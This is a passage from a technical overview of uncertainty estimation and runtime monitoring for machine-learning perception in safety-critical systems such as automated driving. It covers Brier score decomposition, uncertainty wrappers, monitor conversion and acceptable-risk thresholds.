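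In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (2020), Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues compared these four methods with plain softmax on handwritten digits, small photographs of everyday objects and German traffic signs. They set a confidence threshold above which a system would act on an output. They then calculated the share of all images with a wrong output above the threshold, which measures danger, and the share with a correct output above it, which measures availability.

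Ensembles gave the best results on all three collections. On the photographs, the share of confident errors could fall from almost 12% to 2%, but only if the share of confident correct outputs fell to 75%, leaving 23% of images on which the system would refuse to act. On traffic signs, plain softmax did almost as well as dropout and learned confidence, though no threshold brought its errors as low as theirs. Henne and colleagues attribute softmax's good result to the small six-layer network they used. With a deeper network, the softmax values for the photographs were clearly more overconfident. Their ranking also reflects differences between networks, because they ran learned confidence on the deeper network, where it worked better, and most of the other methods on the small one.

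Dropout sampling can take even more computing time than an ensemble. Henne and colleagues used 7 networks for the ensemble and 100 passes per image for dropout. At 10 frames per second, dropout would then need 1,000 passes per second, although 10 to 20 passes per image already gave good results. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) describes an ensemble for traffic signs that needs less computation. Since the car sees the same sign in many frames, it can run a different member on each frame and combine the results. In the researchers' tests, this kept the benefits of an ensemble while using only as much computation as a single network.

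The more recent *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) calls uncertainty quantification "a largely unsolved problem". It compares estimates from binary classifiers and finds that the methods don't necessarily behave as users expect on data unlike the training data. Part of the difficulty is that an estimator can't give an unbiased estimate of the error frequency if it drifts towards a fixed value as examples run out. Yet many people would like it to return "don't know", say 50%, wherever it has seen no examples. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) still lists overconfidence among the problems of models trained on limited or noisy data.

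Dropout and ensembles also have a more basic weakness. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that these methods only produce more outputs from networks, whereas a statistician who repeats an experiment gets new results from the world. Agreement among networks that learned from the same images therefore does not guarantee any particular error rate, and engineers have to check that agreement against labelled data.

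### Calibration and the Brier score

Checking estimates against data requires a measure of their quality. The usual one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimate and what happened. For N outputs with uncertainty estimates u_i, let e_i be 1 if output i was wrong and 0 if it was right. Then

bs = (1/N) · Σ (u_i − e_i)²

Lower is better. To see where a score comes from, statisticians sort the outputs into groups with the same estimate. Let group g have n_g outputs, the estimate u_g and the observed error rate r_g, and let r be the error rate over all outputs. The score splits into three parts:

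- variance: var = r(1 − r)
- resolution: res = Σ (n_g/N) · (r_g − r)²
- unreliability: unr = Σ (n_g/N) · (u_g − r_g)²

with bs = var − res + unr. The variance depends only on how often the network is wrong. Resolution measures how far the groups' error rates differ from the average, so a high value means that the estimator separates safe situations from risky ones. Unreliability measures how far the estimates are from the observed error rates, and is zero for a perfectly calibrated estimator.

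The sign reader from the temperature-scaling example might get 40 of 8,000 readings wrong in dry weather and 160 of 2,000 wrong in rain. Its overall error rate would then be 2%, with a variance of 0.0196. The table compares four ways of estimating the sign reader's uncertainty.

| Estimate | Resolution | Unreliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% always | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| 0.5% in dry weather, 8% in rain | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0187 |
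| 0.01% always | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0200 |
| 3.99% always | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0200 |

The first estimator is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless to the planner, because it gives no reason to drive differently in rain, where the network is wrong four times as often as estimated. The second estimator's estimates for the two situations differ by a factor of 16, yet its Brier score is only about 5% lower. When errors are rare, most of the score is variance that no estimator can influence, so engineers need to look at the score's components as well as the total.

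The last two rows have the same score, but the third estimator understates the danger by a factor of 200 and the fourth overstates it by a factor of two. Safety engineers care much more about understated danger. Researchers who work on uncertainty wrappers therefore separately report overconfidence, which is the part of unreliability that comes from estimates below the observed error rate.

### How an uncertainty wrapper works

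The uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019), estimates a network's error rate from outside, without changing the network. Kläs had argued a year earlier for keeping the two separate because the information that helps predict errors is often different from the information that helps classify. For example, a rain sensor's reading doesn't help distinguish a "30" sign from an "80" sign, but it helps considerably in predicting how often the network confuses them. Because the wrapper treats the network as a black box, engineers can also add it to a finished product. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project of this kind with the engineering company IAV.

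To build one for the sign reader, engineers first choose quality factors, which are conditions that plausibly affect the error rate, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. They then need a way to measure each factor while the car is driving, such as a sensor or a second network that detects rain in the image.

They then run the sign reader on labelled images and record each image's quality factors and whether the output was right. A standard algorithm builds a decision tree from these records. It finds the yes-or-no question that best separates right outputs from wrong ones, such as "more than 2 mm of rain per hour?", splits the records by the answer, and repeats the search in each part. Each end point of the tree, called a leaf, is a group of situations with similar error rates. A person can read the tree and see why an estimate is high.

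The error rates in these leaves are too low to use directly, because the algorithm selected questions that happened to fit these particular records. Engineers therefore run a second set of labelled images through the finished tree and count the readings and errors in each leaf again. They use the two counts to compute an upper bound on the leaf's error rate. During operation, the wrapper only has to follow the questions to a leaf and look up its bound.

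A separate part of the wrapper does the scope check, for instance by comparing the car's GPS position with the borders of Germany. Engineers can't collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst there and treat every output as wrong. If s is the probability of being out of scope and u the bound from the leaf, the two combine to

total uncertainty = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − u)

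If the bound for rain is 1.7% and the chance that the car is out of scope is 0.5%, the total is about 2.2%. However, a GPS check can't detect a new type of sign inside Germany.

### From an error count to an upper bound

If a leaf has n readings and k errors, its observed error rate is k/n, but the true rate could be higher because the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance. The wrapper therefore uses the highest error rate compatible with the count at a chosen confidence level. In a standard version of this calculation, the bound u at 99.99% confidence is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors in n readings is 0.01%.

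For a leaf without errors the calculation is short. If the true rate is u, the probability of n correct readings in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.0001 gives

u = 1 − 0.0001^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.0001)/n ≈ 9.2/n

The 0.2% bound that Kläs and Jöckel use for dry weather in Mannheim would require about 4,600 readings with no errors. A bound of one error in 100,000 would require about 920,000. If some readings are wrong, more readings are needed to reach the same bound. With 47 errors in 4,600 readings, the observed error rate is 1.0% and the bound is 1.7%, the figure that Kläs and Jöckel give for rain.

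The next table shows how the bound depends on the number of readings when the observed error rate stays at 0.22%.

| Readings in the leaf | Errors | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 4,600 | 10 | 0.37% | 0.60% |
| 46,000 | 100 | 0.26% | 0.31% |

With few readings, most of the bound reflects the shortage of data, and the network may be much better than the bound suggests. This limits how finely engineers can divide the situations. Each additional question in the tree can improve the resolution, but it also leaves fewer readings in each leaf, which raises the bounds. Rare conditions require the most labeling. If heavy snow occurs in one reading in 1,000, engineers would have to label 4.6 million ordinary readings to get 4,600 in snow, unless they specifically collect readings in snow.

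The 99.99% confidence level is different from the uncertainty. It means that if engineers repeated the whole data collection many times, the bound for a given leaf would fall below the true error rate in at most one repetition out of 10,000. In a tree with 50 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low can therefore reach 0.5%. At 95% confidence, two or three of the 50 bounds could easily be too low.

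### What the readings have to be like

The calculation treats the readings in a leaf like draws from one large urn, which requires several things of them.

The test data in each leaf must be representative of the situations in that leaf that the car will meet. If the test data in a leaf for rain come mostly from light rain by day, the leaf's bound is a poor guide to the error rate of a car that mostly drives through light rain at night, unless the tree also splits on darkness. Even with a perfect sample, the bound applies to the average of the leaf, and the wrapper doesn't distinguish situations within it that can be far more dangerous. The labels must also be right, and conditions must stay as they were when the engineers collected the data.

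The readings must also be independent, which camera images rarely are. Suppose the 4,600 correct readings come from 230 drives past a sign, with 20 frames each, and the frames from any one drive are always either all right or all wrong. The engineers then have only 230 independent observations, and the bound rises from 0.2% to 3.9%. Real frames from the same drive are usually partly correlated, so the correct bound usually lies between these two figures, but it can't be calculated from the number of frames alone.

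### How wrappers have performed

Most of the published tests come from Fraunhofer IESE, which developed the wrapper. In 2021, Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles, including under unfavourable conditions such as limited training data. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) summarise the comparison in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, reporting that wrappers were especially useful under such conditions.

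Conformal prediction also comes with a statistical guarantee. It outputs a set of classes, for example "50 or 80", that contains the correct class with a chosen probability. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) explains that the method is appealing because an uncertainty model built with deep learning may be as unreliable as the model it checks. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods and found that the wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single outputs, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets, a combination of the two adapted best to the situation. A planner that needs one speed limit can use a single class with a bound more directly than a set, though a set shows the alternatives.

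If a decision tree splits cases by whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, its estimate can jump as the distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, although the real risk hardly changes. Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to soften such boundaries. One was a random forest, which averages many different trees. The other four were fuzzy trees and soft trees, each tested singly and as ensembles. Both kinds of tree send a case down several branches at once, with weights that change gradually, and average the leaves at the end.

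The task was to detect pedestrians up to 25 metres away in the CARLA driving simulator using YOLOv3, a widely used network that its developers had trained on ordinary photographs. For the calibration and evaluation data, Gerber and colleagues drew the weather at random from ten years of German records. They used about 1.2 million data points to build the trees, 402,000 to calculate the bounds at 99.99% confidence and 401,000 to evaluate them. The table shows the results for the single tree and three of the alternatives. Unspecificity is the variance minus the resolution, so low values are better in every column.

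| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.00001 | 0.162 | 0.107 |

The variance was 0.203, so the tree's resolution removed about 40% of it, and poor calibration contributed almost nothing to the remaining score. The forest had a slightly lower Brier score, but Gerber and colleagues consider it less attractive because its unreliability and overconfidence were much higher.

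The last three columns are probably misleading for the softened methods. The decomposition needs groups of outputs with the same estimate. A hard tree provides one such group per leaf, but a soft tree gives almost every case its own value. If each group contains a single output, its observed error rate is either 0 or 100%. Unspecificity then falls to zero and the whole Brier score counts as unreliability, which is the pattern in the last row. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that a soft tree can use factors such as weather and distance to separate right detections from wrong ones almost perfectly. The Brier score itself does not depend on the grouping, and it is about equal for the forest and the hard tree and worse for the soft tree.

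A hard tree's estimates are also easier to justify, regardless of these numbers, because each comes from counting the errors in one group of situations. A fuzzy tree averages over several leaves, so its bound lacks this simple justification. Its estimates are harder to explain too, because a fuzzy tree with eight levels can involve up to 256 leaves in one estimate. Engineers who find the jumps in the hard tree's estimates a nuisance might prefer to deal with them in the planner.

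Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, also applied the method outside driving, to flow cytometry, in which a machine passes blood cells through laser beams one at a time and measures the light from fluorescent markers. Specialists normally sort the cells into types by drawing boundaries in plots of these measurements. The researchers trained four small networks to do the sorting, one for lymphocytes and one for each of three lymphocyte subtypes, and put a wrapper around each. They split samples from 100 healthy donors, each with around 65,000 measured events, into 33 for training, 33 for calibration at 99% confidence and 34 for testing.

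Rain and darkness are not relevant here, so the team used other quality factors. In addition to the marker intensities, they used the density of similar cells in the same sample and the share of cells in the surrounding cluster with the same label. The best combination reduced the Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0043 for natural killer cells, the hardest type, and from 0.0031 to 0.0026 for lymphocytes as a whole. The additional factors gave no improvement for B cells, which the network already labelled correctly nearly always.

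Doctors are mostly interested in the share of each cell type, so the study used the wrappers' estimates to set limits on that share. Suppose a network assigns 300 of 1,000 cells to a type with an uncertainty of 2% each, and excludes the other 700 with an uncertainty of 1% each. About 6 of the 300 may be wrongly included and about 7 of the 700 wrongly excluded, so the range is 294 to 307 cells. The ranges in the study usually contained the true share and were wider for samples with larger errors.

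The wrapper's uncertainty bounds were sometimes too narrow. In one sample, the network misclassified a cluster of natural killer cells, and the wrapper marked only some of them as uncertain. The researchers suspect that the cause was the assumption that events are independent. They calibrated on 2.3 million events, but these came from only 33 people, and cells from the same blood sample resemble each other. In the extreme case, where all cells of a donor are right or wrong together, 33 flawless samples could at best support an upper bound of 13% on the error rate at 99% confidence. The researchers add that independent data would require an unrealistic number of blood samples.

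### Testing an estimate that has no true value

Aravantinos and Schlicht raise an objection that applies to every method so far. Developers can compare a predicted class with a label, but no label exists for the uncertainty. If two classifiers both identify a pedestrian correctly, one with an uncertainty of 1% and the other with 10%, developers can't tell which estimate is better. Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest that people could annotate images with margins of doubt, for example around the edges of a box, although this would only cover the limits of the sensor and not the gaps in the training. They think it more promising to measure how many errors an uncertainty threshold catches, without trying to interpret the number itself.

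An uncertainty estimate can't be tested on a single image, because the network's output for that image is either right or wrong. The estimate is better understood as a statement about a group of outputs, which engineers can test. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) note in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that uncertainty labels are rarely available, so most quality measures are statistics over datasets. A common one, the expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bands by their estimates and averages the gap between the estimated and observed error rates across the bands.

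A test of this kind can refute an estimate. If a leaf has a bound of 0.2%, then 4,600 new, independent readings should contain about nine errors at most, allowing for chance. If the testers find 25, the bound is almost certainly wrong under the test conditions, because the probability of that many errors at a true rate of 0.2% is less than 0.01%.

This also resolves the puzzle of the two classifiers. Two calibrated estimators can give different error probabilities for the same image, even when they assess the same network, because they place the image in different groups. For example, the network might be wrong on 1.7% of all images taken in rain and on 6% of those taken in rain at night. Both numbers are correct for their group, but the second is more useful for a car driving in the rain at night. The resolution term of the Brier score measures this kind of advantage over a whole dataset.

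The reply has limits. An average over many groups can look good while the estimates for one small, dangerous group are badly off, and Sicking and colleagues mention measures that concentrate on the worst cases for this reason. Testers also cannot check a group they have not defined. The labels can be wrong too. In one of the blood samples, the wrapper gave high uncertainties to a cluster of cells that the network had classified correctly and the specialist had mislabelled. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, therefore treats faulty confidence values as a separate risk that assessors must examine. For very low estimates, the main obstacle is the amount of data. At an error rate of 0.00001, testers would see one error in 100,000 independent readings on average, so even with a sample of that size they could hardly tell a correct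 estimate from one that is half the true rate.

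## How error detection and uncertainty estimation differ

Engineers can turn any uncertainty estimate into an error detector by setting a threshold. If they discard every sign reading whose estimated uncertainty is above 5%, the planner receives only a pass or fail, as it would from a runtime monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classes ensembles and dropout, which are both used to estimate uncertainty, as one family of monitors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) similarly proposes using calibrated estimates to determine whether the landing system is available. Conversely, *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) feeds the output of a detector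 for unfamiliar data into a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely various causes are to lead to a failure.

The two approaches differ mainly in what the next component receives and in what engineers have to check.

| | Error detection | Uncertainty estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this output wrong? | How likely is this output to be wrong in a particular way? |
| Form of the answer | Yes or no | A probability, or an upper bound on one |
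| What validates it | Coverage and false alarm rate on labelled data | Observed error rates among outputs with the same estimate |
| What the next component can do | Use the output or discard it | Also weigh it against other sources and the consequences of an error |
| What is left without an answer | No alarm, so the system uses the output as if it were right | No estimate, so the system can assume the worst |

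A system can notice when an uncertainty estimate is missing and plan cautiously. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports that 89 of the 973 objects its robots detected had no usable confidence value. The system kept all 89 and treated them as maximally uncertain, because discarding them would have removed real obstacles from its calculations. An error monitor, by contrast, raises no alert when it misses an error, so the planner cannot distinguish a missed error from a correct output.

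### Whether an error has degrees

Aravantinos and Schlicht start from the list of faults that a detection mechanism has to catch, such as "pedestrian mistaken for a car". Each fault is either present or absent in a given image, so a continuous uncertainty estimate is only a tool for telling these two cases apart. Engineers should judge it by its diagnostic coverage at a chosen threshold. If the coverage is too low for the required integrity level, they need further safety measures.

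The list can treat angle errors of different sizes as separate faults with different integrity levels. This grading describes how severe an error is, but the planner may also need an estimate of how likely it is.

The argument that a fault is either present or absent is weaker than it seems, because the car has to act without being able to tell whether a reading of "50" is right or wrong. Elsewhere in their paper, Aravantinos and Schlicht accept a principle that also applies to errors that may already have happened. To justify treating network failures as random, they quote a textbook by Fenton and Neil, who hold that people should reason about a past event they know incompletely as they would about an uncertain future one.

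They also acknowledge that uncertainty estimates might help a voter, a component that arbitrates between contradictory outputs. Suppose the camera reads a speed limit of 50, the map lists 30, and neither triggers an alarm. With only yes-or-no error signals, the voter has no basis for choosing between them. Estimates that the camera's reading has a 4% chance of error and the map's entry 1% would provide a reason to choose the map.

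Groß and colleagues start with the component that has to act. They treat error handling as a special case of uncertainty handling that considers only the values 0 and 1, and they design reactions to the values in between. They agree with Aravantinos and Schlicht that engineers must first specify the failure mode. In their example, a car estimates how much grip the car ahead has on the road. If the estimate is too low, the following car underestimates how hard the car ahead can brake and drives too close. An estimate that is too high only makes it keep a longer distance.

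### Full uncertainty and certain failure

In the same paper, Groß and colleagues use "uncertainty" for an upper bound on the probability of failure, like the one that an uncertainty wrapper calculates. If this bound is 100%, the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, whereas a failure probability of 100% means that the failure mode is definitely present.

A planner could use a detected error differently from an uncertainty estimate. The sign reader's "50" in New York has an uncertainty of 100%, but it may well be right, so the planner can't rule out any limit. If the car could somehow detect that the failure mode "limit read too high" was present, the planner could infer that the real limit was below 50.

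Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use a notation that keeps the two cases apart. It divides an opinion about a component into belief b that it works, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

An opinion is "vacuous" when there are no observations (u = 1) and "absolute" when failure is certain (d = 1). Herd and colleagues applied this to an object detector tested on American driving images. Their test data contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The observed miss rate is 100%, but the formulas give d = 1/3 and u = 2/3 because one truck is very little evidence. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 and missed 17. This gives d = 0.71 and u = 0.08, so the evidence that the detector is unreliable is much stronger.

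A single upper bound can't distinguish between knowing nothing and being certain of failure, because it is 100% in both cases. The distinction matters to developers, who need more test data in the first case and probably a better detector in the second. It may not matter much for the car, which shouldn't rely on the output in either case. Definitions of uncertainty also vary within the same research group. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) defines uncertainty as the probability of a specific failure mode, which removes the distinction.

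### Turning a monitor's rates into probabilities

The two positions are closer than they sound once engineers know a monitor's error rates. For example, the sign reader's monitor described earlier catches 90% of errors and rejects 5% of correct readings. If 1% of readings are wrong, 10,000 readings divide as follows.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
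| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 | 0.11% |

The monitor is therefore an uncertainty estimator with two values, 15% and 0.11%. In general, for an error rate p, coverage c and false alarm rate f, the probabilities are

P(wrong, if flagged) = cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

P(wrong, if not flagged) = (1 − c)p / ((1 − c)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

Neither value in the example is 0 or 1. A system that treats every flagged reading as fully uncertain is cautious, because most of those readings are right. If it treats every other reading as certain, it underestimates the risk, though only slightly in this example. Safety engineers who follow Aravantinos and Schlicht account for the remaining 0.11% when they decide whether the coverage is sufficient, before the car goes on the road, but the car does not use the figure while driving.

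The probabilities in these formulas depend on how often the network is wrong, as well as on the monitor's coverage and false alarm rate. If the same monitor keeps both rates in weather where the network is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of error rises to 67% for flagged readings and 1.2% for the others. Engineers who convert a monitor's rates into probabilities therefore need to know the network's error rate in the conditions where the car will use it.

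Dario and colleagues provide real figures for such a conversion. Their network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways and counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or detected one that was not there. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Another compared brightness and three other image properties with the training data, and a third looked for unusual values inside the network. The table shows their results after conversion.

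| Monitor | Coverage | Images flagged | Wrong if flagged | Wrong if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 20% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 11% | 38% | 18% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 24% | 18% |

The position monitor has slightly better coverage than the other two. But the images it flags are almost as likely to be free of errors as the rest: 22% of flagged images contain an error, compared with 20% of the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Only the monitor inside the network flags images that are clearly more likely to contain an error. Combined, the monitors catch nearly half the errors, but they discard 41% of all images, and discarding that many at random would catch about 41% of the errors.

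This comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two monitors, which are meant to detect unsuitable conditions rather than errors. The image-property monitor flagged every image with the heaviest artificial noise, and the model was wrong on 82% of them, compared with 21% of the images the monitor flagged in the ordinary test set. The probability of error after an alarm therefore depends on the conditions. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

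### When the lost detail matters

A two-valued estimate averages over situations that may differ greatly. Suppose the sign reader misreads 0.2% of signs in dry weather and 8.2% in rain, and one reading in ten is made in rain, giving the overall error rate of 1%. If the monitor's coverage and false alarm rate are the same in both conditions, the chances of error are as follows.

| | Dry | Rain | All weather |
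|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 0.02% | 0.9% | 0.11% |
| Flagged | 3.5% | 62% | 15% |

Suppose the monitor accepts two readings of "50", one from an empty country road in dry weather and the other from a street beside a school in rain. The second is about 44 times as likely to be wrong, and an error there could kill a child. If the designers accept a 2% chance of error on the country road and 0.2% beside the school, the car should use the first reading but slow down instead of relying on the second. With only the average error rate of 0.11%, it would use both. Detecting the school would not solve this, because the car also needs the network's error rate in rain.

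The designers could reject every camera reading near schools, but they would then lose the readings taken in dry weather, which easily meet the limit. They could also record the monitor's rates separately for dry weather and rain, and have the car look up the rates for the current weather. That would preserve the difference between the two conditions, but the result would be a simple uncertainty wrapper.

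Averages hide large differences between conditions in real detectors too. In Herd and colleagues' tests, the detector found 65% of people both overall and in clear daylight, but it performed poorly in fog.

The extra detail in an uncertainty estimate matters only if it can change what the system does. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a robot that takes instructions in words and estimates whether each one is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Its operator assigns a loss to each combination of condition and action, for example 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. The robot picks the action with the lowest expected loss. In a simpler version, every instruction would be either clear or unsafe, the robot could only execute or refuse, and correct decisions would have zero loss. If p is the probability that an instruction is unsafe, the expected loss is 20p for executing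 it and 4(1 − p) for refusing it. The robot would therefore refuse when p is above 1/6, or about 17%.

This robot would execute an instruction whether p was 1% or 10%, so a detector that only separates cases below 17% from those above it would lead to the same decisions as p itself. The same holds for a car whose only fallback is to stop, as long as the consequences of stopping and of continuing don't vary. Aravantinos and Schlicht's approach fits such systems well, and engineers using it don't have to validate a whole range of probabilities. The actual CATWAY robot can also ask the person what they meant, and a single yes-or-no signal isn't enough to choose among three actions.

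The extra detail in a graded uncertainty estimate is useful only if uncertainty rises with the danger. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) use a learned driving system's confidence to set how cautiously a safety filter corrects its actions, and they report encouraging preliminary simulations. They expect this to improve safety outside the filter's intended conditions only if confidence is low where the filter's assumptions fail and the driving system is likely to act unsafely. A graded estimate that shows high confidence in dangerous situations and low confidence in safe ones could do more harm than a crude alarm.

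### What a correct probability leaves open

Even if the 0.9% for the school street is exactly right, the designers still have to decide whether it is low enough. More test data wouldn't settle that decision, which depends on how they value safety against delay. *CATWAY* states explicitly that its losses represent a preference and are not estimates.

The probability of an error doesn't measure how much harm it would cause, so it isn't enough to decide what the car should do. In the multi-robot system, detection confidence explained about 9% of the variation in the calculated risk, while the positions and shapes of the obstacles explained about 37%. A safety margin based only on confidence would have been smallest around the closest and most safety-critical class of object.

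Even when each component's error probability is correct, the combined probability depends on how often the errors coincide. If a planner relies on both a speed limit and a distance, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can range from 1% to 2%. Groß and colleagues leave such dependencies between components, and between successive moments, as an open problem.

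A probability that is correct today may not stay correct. Herd and colleagues' method updates its estimates during operation but gives old and new observations equal weight. If the detector gets worse after a long period of good results, those results can keep its estimated reliability too high.

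## Deciding how much uncertainty is acceptable

Acceptable uncertainty is the highest uncertainty at which a system may still act on an output. To set it, designers must work out the risk an error creates, decide how much risk to accept, and turn that decision into an uncertainty limit for individual outputs.

### From a probability of error to a risk

An error does harm only if it meets a situation in which it matters. If the sign reader outputs "50" in a 30 zone, someone gets hurt only if the planner adopts the wrong limit, a person steps into the road at that moment, and the extra speed keeps the car from stopping in time. Vasudevan, Abdullatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework to Handle Uncertainties of Machine Learning Models*, write this as

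risk = severity · exposure · likelihood

where exposure describes how often the vehicle is in a position for the hazard to occur.

A less likely error can carry a greater risk. The limits given earlier allow a 2% chance of error on an empty country road and a 0.2% chance beside a school. If a wrong reading coincides with a person in the road once in 100,000 cases on the country road and once in 1,000 cases beside the school, the chance of a dangerous encounter is 2 in 10 million per reading on the country road and 2 in a million beside the school. The risk is ten times as high beside the school, even though the limit there is ten times as strict. To make the risks equal, the designers would have to lower the school's limit to 0.02%.

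ISO 26262 uses classes instead of such numbers. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones, and for exposure, from E0 to E4. They also rate controllability, which describes how well a typical driver could still prevent the injury, from C0 to C3. The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. A hazard with S3, E4 and C3 gets level D, the strictest. As Vasudevan and colleagues point out, controllability is always C3 if no human is driving.

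The level describes how much a failure would matter. None of these ratings depends on how often the function fails, so a network that errs once in a million readings gets the same level as one that errs once in ten, if both do the same job in the same car. Designers still need a way to derive a permitted probability of failure from the level.

### Weighing a needless stop against a collision

Decision theory offers a direct way to derive a limit. Suppose the car can only brake or continue, and the probability of an obstacle ahead is p. Needless braking costs c, failing to brake for a real obstacle costs L, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected loss is then (1 − p)c for braking and pL for continuing, so the car should brake when

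p > c / (c + L)

The robot in *CATWAY* chose between executing and refusing instructions by the same reasoning.

If a needless hard stop on an empty road does 1 unit of harm and hitting an obstacle does 10,000, the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle exceeds 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. With a lorry close behind, a needless hard stop could cause a rear-end collision. If that raises the expected harm of the stop to 100 units, the threshold rises to about 1%. At an estimated 0.5% chance of an obstacle, the car should therefore brake on the empty road but continue in front of the lorry, if those are its only two options.

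The formula assumes that braking always prevents the collision. If the car is already too close and braking only reduces the loss from L to K, the threshold rises to c/(c + L − K) because braking prevents less of the loss.

Chow's rule, a classic result from research on automatic character recognition, applies the same idea to a classifier that may decline to answer. If a rejection incurs a loss of r and a wrong output a loss of e, the classifier should reject whenever its probability of error exceeds r/e. The formula differs from the braking rule because a rejection incurs r whether or not the output was right, while braking incurs c only when it was needless. If falling back on the map is a loss of 1 unit and adopting a wrong limit is a loss of 50, the car should reject readings with more than a 2% chance of error. It would accept the "50" read in the rain in Mannheim, because the 1.7%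 bound for that reading is below the threshold.

Suppose the sign reader is wrong on 2% of signs, and the system omits three quarters of these wrong readings, plus correct readings amounting to 5% of the total. Errors fall to 0.5% of all readings, and the car loses 6.5% of its readings. With the costs above, the average loss per reading falls from 1 unit to about 0.3. By Chow's reasoning this is a clear improvement. It may still not be enough, because Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues say in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that designers should prove that a critical component's probability of failure is below a specific threshold. If that threshold were 0.1%, this sign reader would not meet it.

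An upper bound like the uncertainty wrapper's is also poorly suited to the expected-loss rule. In the earlier example with 10 errors in 4,600 readings, the observed error rate was 0.22% and the bound was 0.60%. With a threshold of 0.5%, a car would reject the reading if it used the bound but accept it if it used the observed rate. Using the observed rate will usually lead to lower average losses. The bound is the better choice for designers who have to guarantee that the car stays below a limit.

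### The case for a fixed limit

In the braking rule, the threshold rises with c, so a car whose operator weighs delays heavily will keep going at a higher probability of an obstacle. The rule also requires assigning a value to a human life, and it puts pedestrians at risk to save passengers time. A fixed limit avoids these problems, and an authority can check it without knowing how the manufacturer values a delay.

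Aviation defines safety as the "state in which risk is acceptable" (quoted in Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, 2023) and sets fixed limits on the probability of a failure according to its severity. Pai cites American guidance for small aircraft that allows a failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. For a catastrophic failure of a large airliner, the usual limit is 10⁻⁹. Regulators weighed the size of the loss in advance when they set these limits, and the aircraft doesn't repeat the calculation for each decision.

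However, a limit on the probability of error isn't enough to decide between two dangerous actions. If the chance of an obstacle is above the limit and a lorry is close behind, the car shouldn't rely on the road being clear, but the limit doesn't determine whether braking is safer. Zoppi and colleagues note that an aircraft cannot simply stop when its software omits an output. Such cases require some comparison of losses.

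The two approaches can work together if the limit applies to the total harm and the expected-loss rule to single decisions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes an acceptance rule of the first kind. Developers accept a system if the expected harm per distance or time, E[H], is below a limit A_H at a chosen confidence:

E[H] < A_H with confidence 1 − α

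Developers derive an accepted rate of hazardous behaviour from A_H and can divide it further. Suppose they accept one hazardous act in 10 million kilometres, and the car meets low sun on a wet road once in 1,000 kilometres. If this condition were the only cause of hazardous acts, at most one such encounter in 10,000 could lead to one. The division is valid only if developers account for dependencies, for instance between low sun and dirt on the lens.

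A car with poor perception can exceed the overall limit even if it always chooses the available action with the lowest expected loss. Designers then have to improve the perception or exclude the conditions where it is poor from the operational design domain.

### From outputs to hours

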